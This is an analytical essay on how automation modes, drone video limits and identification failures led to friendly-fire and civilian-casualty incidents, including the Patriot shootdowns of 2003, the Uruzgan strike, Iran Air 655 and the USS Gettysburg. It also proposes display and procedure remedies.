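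Some of Hawley's account is also inference, as he partly acknowledges. He cannot tell whether the director didn't know the batteries were in automatic or forgot under pressure, and he does not say whether the director's own display showed their mode. He also inferred that the seeker found the jet by chance, though the MIT physicist Theodore Postol reached a similar conclusion. Postol suggested to MIT Technology Review that batteries close together had picked up each other's radar signals and created false targets, and he noted that the interceptors had changed course sharply to reach the aircraft. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) had attributed the friendly-fire engagements to misclassified tracks. That fits Hawley's later account, in which the system launched at a false track because it was in automatic mode, but the evidence for the best-known case of mode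 confusion in air defence still comes largely from one well-placed witness.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not stopping the interceptor in flight. Hawley considered that criticism hindsight. Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted.

### Training, autonomy or missing information

Hawley's explanation for both losses starts with automation, which had turned the operator from someone who fights the battle into someone who supervises a machine. The Army had not trained operators for that role. After 1991 it reduced both its crews' experience and their training, and the training that remained was mostly rote drill. A general who commanded the Army's air-defence centre described the job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley had warned against relying on the automatic mode in an unpublished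 1992 paper, so his explanation is not just hindsight. He admits, however, that researchers in his field can predict the kinds of error much better than their number or timing.

The Defense Science Board (2005) named three shortfalls. The IFF system performed very poorly, as it already had in exercises. Patriot, radar aircraft and Aegis ships did not share a common picture of the sky. Patriot's largely automatic operation, displays and software suited heavy missile attacks, but this war had 41,000 coalition sorties and only nine engagements of enemy missiles in 30 days. The third shortfall is an example of the base-rate problem. Patriot shot down two coalition aircraft, only about one per 20,000 sorties, but they accounted for two of its 11 engagements, or 18 percent.

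The board called for more operator involvement and control. Hawley agrees that the Army trusted the system too much, but he does not think having a person at the controls is enough, because an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. The Tornado shootdown supports his view. If the battery was in semi-automatic mode, its crew already had the control the board wanted operators to have, and used it to approve the software's mistake. Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon weapons testing, told SpaceNews that operators could have more say without adding much time. Bertuccelli's figures make that plausible, but extra time helps only if the crew has information to check.

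Training alone would not have given the crew that shot down the Tornado much to check either, because they had no IFF reply and only a poor link to battalion. The board of inquiry thought a wider picture would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with broken IFF. This is the strongest evidence for the Defense Science Board's emphasis on the lack of connections between sensors. The F/A-18 shootdown complicates the case for connecting them because, on Central Command's account, communication between the batteries and the centre made things worse, as each took the others' reports as confirmation. If Postol is right about interference, those reports shared a common cause and were worth little more than a single report. Useful confirmation has to come from a sensor that can fail in a different way, such as the radar on an aircraft that has been tracking the jet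 since take-off.

Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, said the board's report showed that the system had performed as designed. That may be true, but it does little to show that the design was sound.

### What the Aegis comparison can show

Kahn and colleagues use Patriot and Aegis to argue that organizations shape how much people rely on automation. The two systems have nearly identical functions, but the Army made automatic engagement the default, while the Navy prefers human decisions. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify a track, and they can do it manually even when the system is running automatically. The Navy warned sailors in a 1991 training manual that the IFF equipment may be faulty.

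This shows that similar machines can be used in different ways, but not that the Navy's way produces fewer mistakes. Kahn and colleagues themselves cite the Vincennes, whose crew misread correct data from Aegis. The cruiser Gettysburg has since shot down a Navy jet, as TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* recounts. Counting such cases reveals little about which approach is safer without knowing how many friendly aircraft each system tracked and in what conditions. A ship also carries its crew and communications with it, while the battery that hit the Tornado was waiting for its equipment to arrive.

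Comparing Patriot's use in 1991 and 2003 is more informative. In 1991 crews used the automatic mode against missiles, and Hawley knows of anecdotal near misses but no friendly aircraft lost. In 2003 less experienced and less thoroughly trained crews used it again, with newer hardware, and the F/A-18 was lost. The Air Force then withdrew the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and Patriot fired no more missiles in the campaign. Army policy put batteries in automatic mode beneath thousands of friendly flights. The mode itself had no setting for a second look, so commanders who wanted one had to improvise it with the launcher switch.

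### Remedies for mode confusion

Most of the written guidance on modes comes from civil aviation. *Automation*, a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's 2003 design standard, requires systems to behave predictably. It also recommends that they tell users their current mode and intended actions, and warn users who select a potentially unsafe mode. The research it cites is mainly on aviation and other civilian automation, so the F/A-18 case is a better test of these remedies for weapons, though it is only one case and Hawley's account of it may be wrong.

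A permanent mode display, the obvious remedy, would have helped a director who did not know the batteries were in automatic mode, provided that it appeared on his screen at battalion as well as on the batteries' screens. It would have helped less if the director had known and forgotten, because people stop noticing a label that never changes.

Announcing transitions deals with that problem by drawing attention to a change. But on 2 April the batteries' engagement mode stayed in automatic while the state of the launchers changed, so an alarm tied to the mode switch would not have sounded. The system has to announce any change that makes the battery able to fire by itself. Too many alerts can also confuse a crew. When ice disrupted the speed readings on Air France Flight 447 in 2009 and the autopilot switched off, the crew received so many warnings that, in one analysis cited by Kahn and colleagues,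 they could hardly recognize what was happening. They stalled the aircraft and it crashed into the Atlantic.

Fewer modes give operators less to remember, but Hawley complains that Patriot has too few settings between manual and automatic. Aegis has more, and its three identification doctrines alone, each on or off, make eight combinations. It would be better to have few modes and let crews set limits within them, such as an area or a class of target, as long as the screen shows those limits. Limits by class of target can still fail if the software misclassifies a track. The Patriot batteries were in automatic mode only for ballistic missiles, but the software had classified the track as one.

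A safe default is hard to define when holding fire can also kill. Hawley accepts automatic operation against a mass missile attack because people could not keep up. Semi-automatic is the better default when there are many friendly aircraft and very few missiles. The standby rule was a safe default of a sort, because it protected aircraft until someone gave an order to leave standby. Leaving a default also needs to be safe, so making the launchers ready should return the battery to semi-automatic unless the crew separately chooses another mode.

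A preview of what the machine will do next best suits the F/A-18 case. The FAA recommends that users be able to visualize the consequences of a decision, whether they or the automation make it. This recommendation is drawn from aviation, not from a trial with weapons. Before the launchers became ready, the console could have shown "Battery will fire on this track in five seconds" and asked whether to proceed. This would have caught the error whether the director was ignorant or forgetful, because he would not have had to work out the result from two settings. It would not have saved the Tornado, because the battery's crew intended to fire.

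### What changed in Patriot

The most immediate change was that the Air Force had to approve any Patriot shot. Hawley reported in 2017 that this restriction was still in force, and he considers it impractical against many ballistic missiles because there is too little time to ask. The Army added oversight to the chain of engagement decisions and accepted that the system can be wrong. It put incidents like those of 2003 into its training and taught operators to question the system's classifications. But it did not make the training much longer, and it still moved people out of the job before they became truly proficient.

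In 2005 the Army told MIT Technology Review that it was also changing hardware, software and procedures, but gave no details. Work to connect the sensors has gone further. A network called IBCS, which links Patriot to other radars and to aircraft, has reached full-rate production and is in service in Poland, according to Defense.info's *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense*, a commentary that strongly favours IBCS. None of these accounts mentions a new way of showing operators which mode the battery is in. Hawley wrote that in tests of Patriot's software upgrades, crews still had incidents like those of 2003, particularly when events departed from the script.

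## Narrow camera views and delayed video for drone operators

Unlike air-defence crews, who judge aircraft from symbols, drone operators see the object itself, but their cameras cover very little ground and the video reaches them late. Operators call the narrow view a soda-straw view because, as Drury, Richer and colleagues explain in *Comparing Situation Awareness for Two Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Human Interface Approaches*, it is like looking through a narrow pipe. The narrow view is an old problem. A US Army briefing slide from 1999, the Federation of American Scientists' *Tactical UAV Sensor Evolution*, applies the label "Soda Straw" to drone sensors going back to the 1980s.

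### What a zoomed camera leaves out

A camera with a field of view of $\theta$ degrees, looking at something $R$ metres away, covers a strip of width

$$w = 2R\tan(\theta/2).$$

At 5 kilometres, a camera with a 1-degree field of view shows an area about 87 metres wide. An operator who centres it on a truck sees roughly 44 metres to either side, so she can't see a house 50 metres away or children walking towards the truck from 100 metres down the road. A square image 87 metres wide covers less than 1 percent of the surrounding square kilometre. She can zoom out to 10 degrees and see 875 metres, but the truck then appears a tenth as wide.

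The example is close to real equipment. The trade publication Defense Update says the Predator drone's standard camera covered an area of 50 by 10 metres from 10,000 feet. That view is also about 1 degree across.

An operator watching a truck through a narrow camera view can pan over to a house, but then she loses sight of the truck and has to remember where each thing was. Researchers around David Woods call this the keyhole effect. For *Overcoming the Keyhole in Human-Robot Coordination*, they built a search-and-rescue simulation based on the response at the World Trade Center. Pilot studies showed that the usual performance measures were inadequate for tasks of control and exploration, so they analysed the fractal geometry of the paths taken through the simulation instead. Performance measures for weapon operators need the same caution, since an operator can find her target quickly and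 still know little about what is next to it.

### Four limits on the picture

People who complain about "bad video" mix up four different limits. The table shows how each one applies to a truck moving at 15 metres a second, 5 kilometres from the camera.

| Limit | What it means | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Field of view | The angle the camera covers | At 1 degree, the picture is 87 m wide |
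| Resolution | The finest detail the picture can show | With 512 pixels across, each covers 17 cm |
| Frame rate | New pictures per second | At five a second, the truck jumps 3 m between pictures |
| Latency | The delay before a picture reaches the screen | At 1.5 seconds, the truck is 22.5 m from where it appears |

Fixing one of these problems does not necessarily fix another. Video at 30 frames a second can be smooth and still two seconds old, and the operator cannot tell its age from the picture.

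Detail, frame rate and delay trade off against one another because the video has to fit through a limited radio link. According to *Drone, Inc*, a report by the campaign group CorpWatch, early Predators sent 512-by-480-pixel video over links that carried 1 to 3 megabits a second. Uncompressed black-and-white video of that size, at 30 frames a second and 8 bits a pixel, needs about 59 megabits a second. The designer therefore has to discard fine detail or whole frames, and compressing the video adds delay.

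### Detecting, recognizing and identifying

Resolution determines what an operator can tell about an object. The usual standard is the Johnson criteria, named after John Johnson, a US Army engineer who tested observers in the 1950s. He measured detail in pairs of light and dark lines across the object's narrower side. For an even chance of success, observers needed about one pair to detect that an object was there, four to recognize its type (a truck, not a tank), and six and a half to identify the model.

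A pair of lines takes at least two pixels. In the example, a truck 1.8 metres high spans about 10 pixels, or five pairs, so the operator can probably tell it is a truck but may not know the model. A person half a metre wide spans three pixels, which is enough for detection but not much more. A rifle barrel is much thinner than one pixel.

Another Army slide from 1999, also published by the Federation of American Scientists, shows how much a sensor's range can depend on the task. With its narrowest view, one sensor had a 90 percent chance of detecting a target at 17.6 kilometres, recognizing it at 8.0 and identifying it at 4.5. With the next wider view, the distances for recognition and identification fell to 4.0 and 2.0 kilometres, so an operator who wanted to see more of the surroundings had to bring the sensor closer to the target.

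Identification in Johnson's sense also covers only the type of object. An operator who can name the make of a pickup still doesn't know whether fighters or farmers are in it. People are even harder to identify than vehicles. CorpWatch rates the first Predators' video at 5 on a quality scale where telling a man from a woman or child requires an 8. In April 2011 a Predator killed two American servicemen in full uniform. When the father of one was shown the video, he could see only blobs.

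### What delay and low frame rates do

*The Effects of Low Frame Rate on a Measure for User Performance* (Reddy, 1997) found that people doing a simple heading task in a desktop virtual environment were significantly slower and less accurate at 2.3 frames a second than at 11.5. A second experiment found that the benefit of extra frames levels off as the rate rises. *Review of Low Frame Rate Effects on Human Performance* (Chen and Thropp, 2007) surveyed more than 50 studies and found strong support for a threshold of about 15 frames a second for many tasks, with acceptable performance at about 10.

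Those thresholds suit steering a camera or following a moving truck, but they are a poor guide for identifying a parked one, because one sharp picture a second may help more than 15 blurred ones. An operator who can trade frame rate for detail could adjust the video to suit each task.

Latency produces the 22.5-metre error in the table, which is half the distance from the centre of the picture to its edge. It also makes the camera harder to control. Suppose the operator pans at 1 degree a second and stops when the truck reaches the centre of her screen. If 1.5 seconds pass between the camera pointing at the truck and her stop command taking effect, the camera turns 1.5 degrees too far and the truck leaves the picture. To keep the overshoot within a quarter of the picture, she would have to pan at a sixth of a degree a second. In practice, people move the camera a little, wait for the picture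 to catch up and move it again, which is slow. *Human Performance Issues and User Interface Design for Teleoperated Robots*, a review of more than 150 papers that Chen also worked on, lists time lags, limited bandwidth and low frame rates among the causes of worse performance.

### The Uruzgan strike

On 21 February 2010, American helicopters attacked three vehicles carrying more than 30 civilians in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan. They killed up to 23 people and injured 12, according to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010). The Los Angeles Times' *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (2011) reports that a Predator crew in Nevada, video analysts in Florida, the crew of an AC-130 gunship and a special operations unit on the ground had tracked the convoy for more than four hours. The ground force was about seven miles away, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's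 *U.S. drone crew blamed for deaths of Afghan civilians*, so its commander depended on what others told him. The analysts typed messages to the drone crew, and a military air controller passed information between the crew and the commander.

The video lacked some of the information the commander needed. After the attack, one of the Americans suggested that the women and children might have stayed in the cars at the stops, where no camera could have shown them through the roof. CorpWatch blames the pixelated picture for the failure to recognize the women and children who did get out. By its quality scale, the Predator's video could not distinguish men from women or reliably show that someone was holding a rifle.

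The count that reached the helicopters was 21 males and no females, although the drone crew could have reported several people and said that they could not tell their sex or whether they were armed. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, a reconstruction by the geographer Derek Gregory, traces how the crew's vocabulary changed. At 5:34 a.m. the pilot and camera operator thought they saw a man with a rifle, and the analysts sent a message about "a possible weapon". The crew then switched from "individuals", "passengers" and "guys" to "military-age males", a term that specifies sex and age, though the video could establish neither. The crew also interpreted a brief scuffle as the possible use of human shields.

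Other information was visible in the video but was lost as people passed it on. Observers saw two children but reported them inaccurately, according to CTV News' *U.S. drone crew blamed in Afghan civilian deaths*. The official summary says drone personnel ignored or downplayed signs that the convoy was not an attacking force, and that command posts failed to pass on evidence that it was no threat. The commander did not clearly understand where the vehicles were or which way they were heading, though even a blurred picture can show both.

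A sharper picture would probably still have helped. The helicopter crew stopped firing when it saw brightly coloured clothing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). But people who discounted children they had seen might have discounted women too. Latency and frame rate seem to have mattered little, since everyone had hours to watch. General Stanley McChrystal, the coalition commander, reprimanded four officers and ordered changes mainly to training and procedures. None of the measures in the official summary concerned the camera or the display.

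### Adding surroundings and labels

The most direct remedy for a narrow camera view is to show the surroundings around it. The US Air Force Research Laboratory tried this by placing live video inside a larger image of computer-generated terrain. In *“Picture-in-Picture” Augmentation of UAV Workstation Video Display*, the arrangement cut the average time people took to designate a landmark by 60 percent, and it helped most when the video was heavily compressed. The method suits landmarks because terrain data can include fixed features such as hills, but not people who have recently arrived.

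Drury and colleagues tested a similar display with 12 employees of a technology company, who watched simulated drone video and marked lost hunters on a paper map. Their marks were off by an average of 54 millimetres with terrain added to the video and 66 with the video alone. The difference was statistically significant, but two participants account for more than half of it, and four did worse with the terrain. The averages also depend on the experimenters' decision to count every unmarked hunter as a 125-millimetre error. The terrain helped people work out where they were looking, but it didn't give them a better view of what was there, and they missed about three hunters with either display.

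Overlays draw labels, borders or routes on the video itself. In *Simulation assessment of synthetic vision system concepts for UAV operations* (Calhoun, Draper and colleagues, 2006), people steered and zoomed a simulated drone camera to find and designate targets. The results suggested that overlaid symbols improve situation awareness, lower workload and shorten the time needed. The experimenters also varied how often the symbols' position data updated, because old data puts symbols in the wrong place.

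Graybeal, Nguyen and Du Bosq (2019), in *Simulating Augmented Reality Spatial Accuracy Requirements for Target Acquisition Tasks*, measured how errors in marker placement affect search time. Eighteen soldiers used a simulated infrared sensor to look for one person with a rifle in a row of unarmed people. A marker pointed to the armed person, either exactly or with an error of 1 to 4 degrees. At the longest range, accurate markers cut search time by about 60 percent. With markers 4 degrees off, soldiers took 8.4 seconds longer than with accurate markers, but were still 23 seconds faster than with no marker. In an earlier trial with a smaller search area, markers 4 degrees off at long range were hardly better than none.

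This is good evidence that a roughly correct pointer speeds up a search, but weak evidence about whether overlays help judgment. Every scene contained exactly one armed person, so a soldier with a misplaced marker only had to keep looking. Soldiers never saw a marker on an unarmed person in a scene where nobody was armed, which is the situation that could kill a civilian. The scenes also had no buildings or vegetation, and the soldiers were not under combat stress.

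Overlays can mislead in several ways:

- **Misplaced symbols.** At 5 kilometres, an error of 4 degrees is 350 metres. CorpWatch reports that even drones' location readings can be 20 metres out, enough to put a label on the neighbour's house.
- **Old data.** In a 2013 military test that CorpWatch describes, Predators and Reapers with analogue video supplied complete location data only once every two to four seconds. If the camera pans at half a degree a second, a symbol that waits two seconds for an update can be a whole screen out of place in a 1-degree view.
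- **Old maps.** Computer-drawn terrain may show an empty field where a refugee camp now stands.
- **Captured attention.** Graybeal and colleagues warn that an overlay can draw the eye away from other critical things in the scene.

Designers can reduce these risks by making stored terrain look clearly different from video, dimming symbols as their data ages, and letting the operator remove the overlay with one button.

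### Prediction and image age

A predictive display estimates the current scene from delayed video. It works best for camera movement, because the computer has a record of the commands it sent. An outline can immediately show where the camera will be pointing, so the operator can stop panning before the delayed video catches up.

Predicting what other people will do is much less reliable. For the truck, the display could multiply speed by delay and draw a marker 22.5 metres ahead. If the driver keeps going, the marker is right. If he turned at a junction just after the camera took the picture, he is 22.5 metres down the side road and 32 metres from the marker, so the prediction is further off than the old picture. To avoid implying false certainty, the display should leave the truck's image where the camera saw it and show a region where the truck could be now, which grows with the delay.

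Showing the age of the picture is simpler. The operator needs it because frozen video of an empty road looks just like live video. A counter reading "2.3 seconds old" is easier to use than a clock time, which she would have to subtract from the current time. The counter should start when the camera takes the picture, because starting when the picture reaches the ground station would leave out the transmission delay.

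### A second sensor and replay

A radar can watch a wide area while the camera focuses on one place. One manufacturer's announcement in Sensors and Systems describes a drone radar that detects moving vehicles and people and points a narrow-view camera at them. The radar would detect a second vehicle approaching from outside the camera's view, but it could not tell who was in it. The 1999 Army slide lists an earlier sensor with wide-area scanning with the note "Too Expensive".

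Drone operators can sometimes identify people they cannot see clearly by contacting them over the radio. CorpWatch quotes an official who ran drones on the US-Mexico border, where operators could not make out the Border Patrol's uniforms and asked agents to wave their arms. This works only with people who have a radio and are on the operator's side.

Replay lets someone check a brief impression, such as whether a man picked up a rifle or a shovel. A second analyst should handle the replay, because the person doing it cannot watch the live picture properly. In Uruzgan, each report of a weapon could have kept the word "possible", linked to the few seconds of video behind it, and listed the sightings of children alongside. The commander's staff could then have checked the video as well as the crew's description. That might not have changed the outcome, because people who expect to see a rifle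 can see one again in the replay.

### First-person-view drones in Ukraine

Pilots steer first-person-view drones by live video from a camera in the nose, usually watched through goggles. These cameras tend to be wide-angle, so the pilot sees plenty of surroundings but little detail. In a 120-degree view that is 720 pixels across, each pixel covers 2.4 metres at a distance of 500 metres, and a truck is a speck. At 50 metres, each pixel covers 24 centimetres, which by Johnson's criteria is about enough to recognize a truck but only to detect a person. A drone flying at 30 metres a second hits 1.7 seconds later, leaving almost no time to abort.

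Jamming, terrain and cheap transmitters often break up the picture as well. Analogue video fills with static but stays current, whereas digital video may freeze on its last good frame. The pilot can see static, but she may need a counter showing the image's age to notice a freeze.

These drones matter because so many are in use. A 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief cites Ukrainian officials who credited drones of all kinds with more than 80 percent of enemy targets destroyed by the end of 2025, and reports that a one-way attack drone can cost as little as $400. It also reports that one brigade lost up to 70 percent of its drone operators in a week. These figures do not measure how often pilots misjudge what they see in degraded video. According to the article, the defence minister wants operators to be able to fly from anywhere in the country. Distance would protect them, but longer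 relays tend to add latency. At 30 metres a second, each extra tenth of a second of delay puts the drone another 3 metres ahead of the position shown in the pilot's video.

Software can take over the final approach when the video fails, but it doesn't improve the pilot's earlier view of the target. A reconnaissance drone with a better camera can improve that view if its crew keeps watching the same vehicle and can contact the pilot before the dive.

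## Identifying targets before firing

Even with a clear picture of an object, an operator has to decide whose it is and whether she is allowed to attack it. In air defence, she usually has no picture and has to rely on a track and a few clues.

### Identity, certainty and lawfulness

Combat identification is the process of classifying a detected object as friend, enemy, neutral or unknown well enough to decide whether to fire. The rules of engagement require positive identification, which means the operator must be reasonably certain that the object is a legitimate target. Whether a target is legitimate depends on the law of armed conflict, which allows attacks on enemy forces and on objects that contribute to military action, but forbids attacks likely to do excessive harm to civilians.

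Settling one of these points does not settle the others. A ship's crew may correctly identify a helicopter as enemy but have no right to attack it because it is a marked air ambulance. A neutral country's trawler becomes a lawful target if it is laying mines for the enemy. A gunner who correctly guesses that a tarpaulin hides a rocket launcher has found a lawful target, but she has to hold fire because she is only guessing. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 acted within the rules for self-defence but was wrong about the aircraft. The lawfulness of an attack can also change while the target's identity stays the same, as when a bus full of civilians stops beside an enemy tank.

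A "hostile" label on a screen therefore covers classification at most.

### How aircraft identify themselves

Cooperative methods, such as IFF, need the object to take part. In military Modes 1 and 2, and in Mode 3, which civil aircraft also use, the transponder replies with a number the crew has set, so the reply shows only that some transponder is using that number. Mode 4 and its replacement, Mode 5, use encryption so that only friendly equipment can reply correctly.

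The computer then has to work out which object sent the reply, from the direction in which the ship's antenna was pointing and the time the reply took. Ignoring the transponder's own short delay, a reply that arrives $t$ seconds after the query comes from a distance of

$$R = ct/2,$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. A reply after 600 microseconds comes from 90 kilometres away. On some equipment the operator sets the distance at which it listens. If she leaves the setting in the wrong place, she can get another aircraft's answer.

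Forces on a position-sharing datalink don't have to be queried. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, writes in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that every aircraft on Link 16, the American military's tactical datalink, automatically transmits its location and identity. These messages help only if they reach the person about to fire. In the 2003 Iraq war, Blue Force Tracker showed commanders where friendly forces were, but Stars and Stripes' *Iraq fratricide rates too high, U.S. says* reports that this wasn't enough when nobody could pass the information to a pilot on a bombing raid.

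### Identification without the aircraft's help

Non-cooperative methods rely on what sensors can observe. The spinning fan blades of a jet engine leave a pattern in the radar echo, which software can compare with a library of patterns from known aircraft types. An aircraft's own radar transmissions can also reveal its type. But an aircraft's type does not show which country operates it. Iran was flying American-built F-14s in 1988, and Kuwait flies F/A-18s.

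Flight profile is even weaker evidence, because a jet returning to its carrier and a missile aimed at that carrier both fly toward it.

Pilots can misidentify aircraft even when they can see them, as happened over northern Iraq in 1994. According to GAO's *Review of USAF Investigation of Fratricide Incident*, under the daily plan F-15 fighters entered the no-fly zone first, to search for hostile aircraft before anyone else arrived. On 14 April, two F-15 pilots found two US Army Black Hawk helicopters already there. They flew past to identify the helicopters, mistook them for Soviet-built Hinds and shot them down, killing 26 people. The pilots may have been more likely to make this mistake because they had no reason to expect friendly helicopters there before them.

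Getting close enough to identify a target by eye also gives up much of a missile's range. An Army officer quoted in Garamone's *Fixes Touted to Combat Friendly Fire Casualties* (1999) complained that weapons could kill from further away than soldiers could tell friend from foe. Friendly fire caused about 17 percent of American casualties in the 1991 Gulf War.

### What a missing IFF reply means

If an operator sees no reply to an identification signal, the aircraft may be an enemy, an airliner with no military transponder, or a friend whose transponder has failed. The aircraft may also have replied, but the ship's own software failed to deliver the reply. A missing reply therefore leaves the aircraft unidentified. How suspicious the operator should be depends on how often friendly aircraft fail to answer.

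Suppose a share $p$ of all tracks are enemy and the rest friendly, the enemy never answers, and a share $m$ of friendly replies fail to appear on the screen. The chance that a silent track is an enemy is then

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)m}.$$

| Friendly replies that fail to appear | Quiet day (1 track in 100 is enemy) | Raid (half the tracks are enemy) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 99% |
| 5% | 17% | 95% |
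| 60% | 1.7% | 63% |
| 100% | 1% | 50% |

In the bottom row, the IFF has failed completely, so the missing reply gives the operator no new information. If she thinks the IFF is working, though, she will interpret the missing reply as if one of the upper rows applied.

Professionals disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. U.S. Naval Institute's *Friend or Foe* (1989) describes a long-standing practice of placing it on the aircraft, so one that fails to prove itself friendly will almost certainly be treated as hostile. A former US fighter pilot took the opposite view after the Kuwait losses of 2026. In a remark reported in NDTV's *US F-15 Fighters Shot Down By Kuwaiti F-18 That Launched 3 Missiles*, he said that flying without a transponder is "not a basis to engage" unless the aircraft also shows hostile intent. The older practice is easier to defend in the top right of the table,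 and the pilot's view in the bottom left. A ship under attack tends to follow the older practice. Eyer says the ships defending the carrier group in the Red Sea in 2024 had to kill anything they had not positively identified as friendly, a rule under which a broken transponder is enough to make a friendly jet a target.

A display can lead an operator to treat an unidentified aircraft as hostile even when no rule tells her to. If the IFF field is blank, she cannot tell whether the aircraft failed to answer four queries, nobody sent one, or the receiver is broken. Colouring unknown tracks amber, between green for friendly and red for hostile, suggests that they are halfway to being enemies. Software can also combine "no reply" with "inbound" and show only the label "hostile". A better display would give each state its own label, such as "asked four times, no reply" or "receiver fault".

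### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in and around the Strait of Hormuz when Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian fighter and fired on it about seven minutes after take-off. Errors affected three pieces of information about the airliner before they reached the captain.

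The Vincennes and a nearby frigate, the Sides, both detected Flight 655, and each gave the airliner a track number. The datalink recognized the duplicate and kept the frigate's number, 4131. The Vincennes's number, 4474, later went to an American aircraft far away. According to later reconstructions, when the captain asked what 4474 was doing, someone read him the data for the American aircraft, which was descending. This would explain why crew members reported a descent although the ship's recordings show that Flight 655 climbed throughout. The explanation remains an inference, and the Navy's inquiry attributed the false reports mainly to stress.

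The IFF reading was also wrong. The airliner answered with a civil code, but one operator also saw a military code that the crew associated with F-14s. The inquiry concluded that he had left his equipment set to receive replies from the distance of the airport while the airliner flew towards the ship. The military reply probably came from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas.

The large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude. Operators had to read it as a number on a small display, which did not indicate whether it was rising or falling. To notice a climb, an operator in the middle of a gun battle had to remember the previous number and compare it with the new one. An arrow beside the number would have shown the direction without this comparison.

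The inquiry, which found that Aegis had worked as designed, also blamed inexperience and what it called scenario fulfilment, meaning that people bent the evidence to fit the attack they expected. It did not treat the displays as a cause of the shootdown, but the review did lead to calls for better ones, including altitude on the large screens. (The Navy also began a research programme on decisions under stress.)

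The display's design deserves more of the blame, because it made people subtract altitudes in their heads under fire. But it did not make the mistake inevitable. At least one officer on the Vincennes said the contact might be a commercial aircraft, and nobody followed it up.

### The Gettysburg

The cruiser Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, local time, it mistook two F/A-18s returning to the carrier for cruise missiles launched by Yemen's Houthi forces and fired at both aircraft. The Navy published its investigation in December 2025.

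The ship had many ways of learning that the jets were friendly:

| Source of information | What happened to it | Account |
|---|---|---|
| IFF | It failed intermittently, sometimes showing old replies or no Mode 5 replies | TWZ |
| Link 16 | It was down for about three hours that evening | Air Force Times |
| The ship's radar | The crew reduced its coverage while a helicopter landed | TWZ |
| A radar aircraft overhead | Its radar had a fault | TWZ |
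| An operator who recognized the jet's radar emissions | He reported it by pressing a button, and the message got stuck in the software | Station HYPO |
| People on the carrier | One said over the radio that the jet was friendly, but did not persist | Station HYPO |

The last two entries are less certain, because Eyer wrote months before the Navy released its findings and did not name his sources. He also says an operator had received a positive Mode 5 reply from the jet before the helicopter landed. When the radar detected the jet again afterwards, someone labelled it an incoming missile.

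The crew also knew little about the flight plan. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group and had no part in planning that night's strikes. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) quotes the finding that the watch team did not understand when the aircraft would return. Air Force Times reports that observers on the ship believed all the aircraft had already landed.

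According to The Washington Times (2025), the operators who took over at the watch change did not know that the IFF was malfunctioning, and the jets appeared on their screens as unknown despite "multiple data points" showing that they were friendly. The display thus kept unknown separate from hostile, but the crew treated the two as the same. This was not foolish, since they believed that every friendly aircraft had landed and that the IFF worked. In that case, an unknown object flying at the carrier during a raid would probably be a missile.

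The ship launched both missiles between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. Greenwich time. The first jet's crew saw the missile turn towards them and ejected before it hit. The second jet's crew accelerated, and the second missile passed about 100 feet, or one to two plane lengths, behind them. The ship tracked a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

A voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The investigation found that the crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire, and that the battle watch captain, who monitored the fight for the strike group's commander, gave no order to stop for almost five minutes. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) reports that the investigation also found that the admiral should have prevented the second shot. He would have had about a minute at most to do so, and an order after five minutes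 could have protected only the third aircraft.

Public accounts differ on how much the equipment mattered. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the shootdown to a lack of joint training, cohesion and "forceful backup" (speaking up until someone listens). It does not mention IFF or Link 16. The Aviationist says that no mechanical failure contributed, but then describes the IFF malfunction. The investigation cites faults in both systems in its verdict on the captain, but it also says that watchstanders across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. Most likely, the faults left the jets unidentified, and poor communication and a false belief about the IFF led the crew to mistake them for missiles. Better training might have prevented this, as might an on-screen warning reading "IFF unreliable".

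The IFF software fault also affected other ships. A senior officer told reporters, including TWZ, that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies since the shootdown. The Navy also started 15 training initiatives. It is unclear from these accounts whether the new software warns operators when identification data stop arriving.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

Much less is known about the most recent case. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) says that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es on the night of 1 March 2026, Washington time, during Iranian air, missile and drone attacks. All six crew members ejected safely. The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report, based on three unnamed people,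 that a single Kuwaiti fighter fired three missiles. The War Zone could not confirm this. NDTV says it is unclear whether the F-15Es had their IFF switched on.

The defenders were under pressure. *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at a Kuwaiti port a day earlier, and that an Army review found no radar had detected it. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that the Congressional Research Service still listed the F-15Es as friendly-fire losses in September 2026. No official explanation seems to have appeared by early December, so the case is not yet evidence for or against any particular safeguard.

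### Safeguards that improve the evidence

Every safeguard against shooting friendly forces lets some threats through or lets them come closer. Friendly fire also leads to missed threats, because it makes troops hesitate. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* reproduces an Army list of the effects of friendly fire, which includes hesitation, loss of initiative and reluctance to use supporting weapons.

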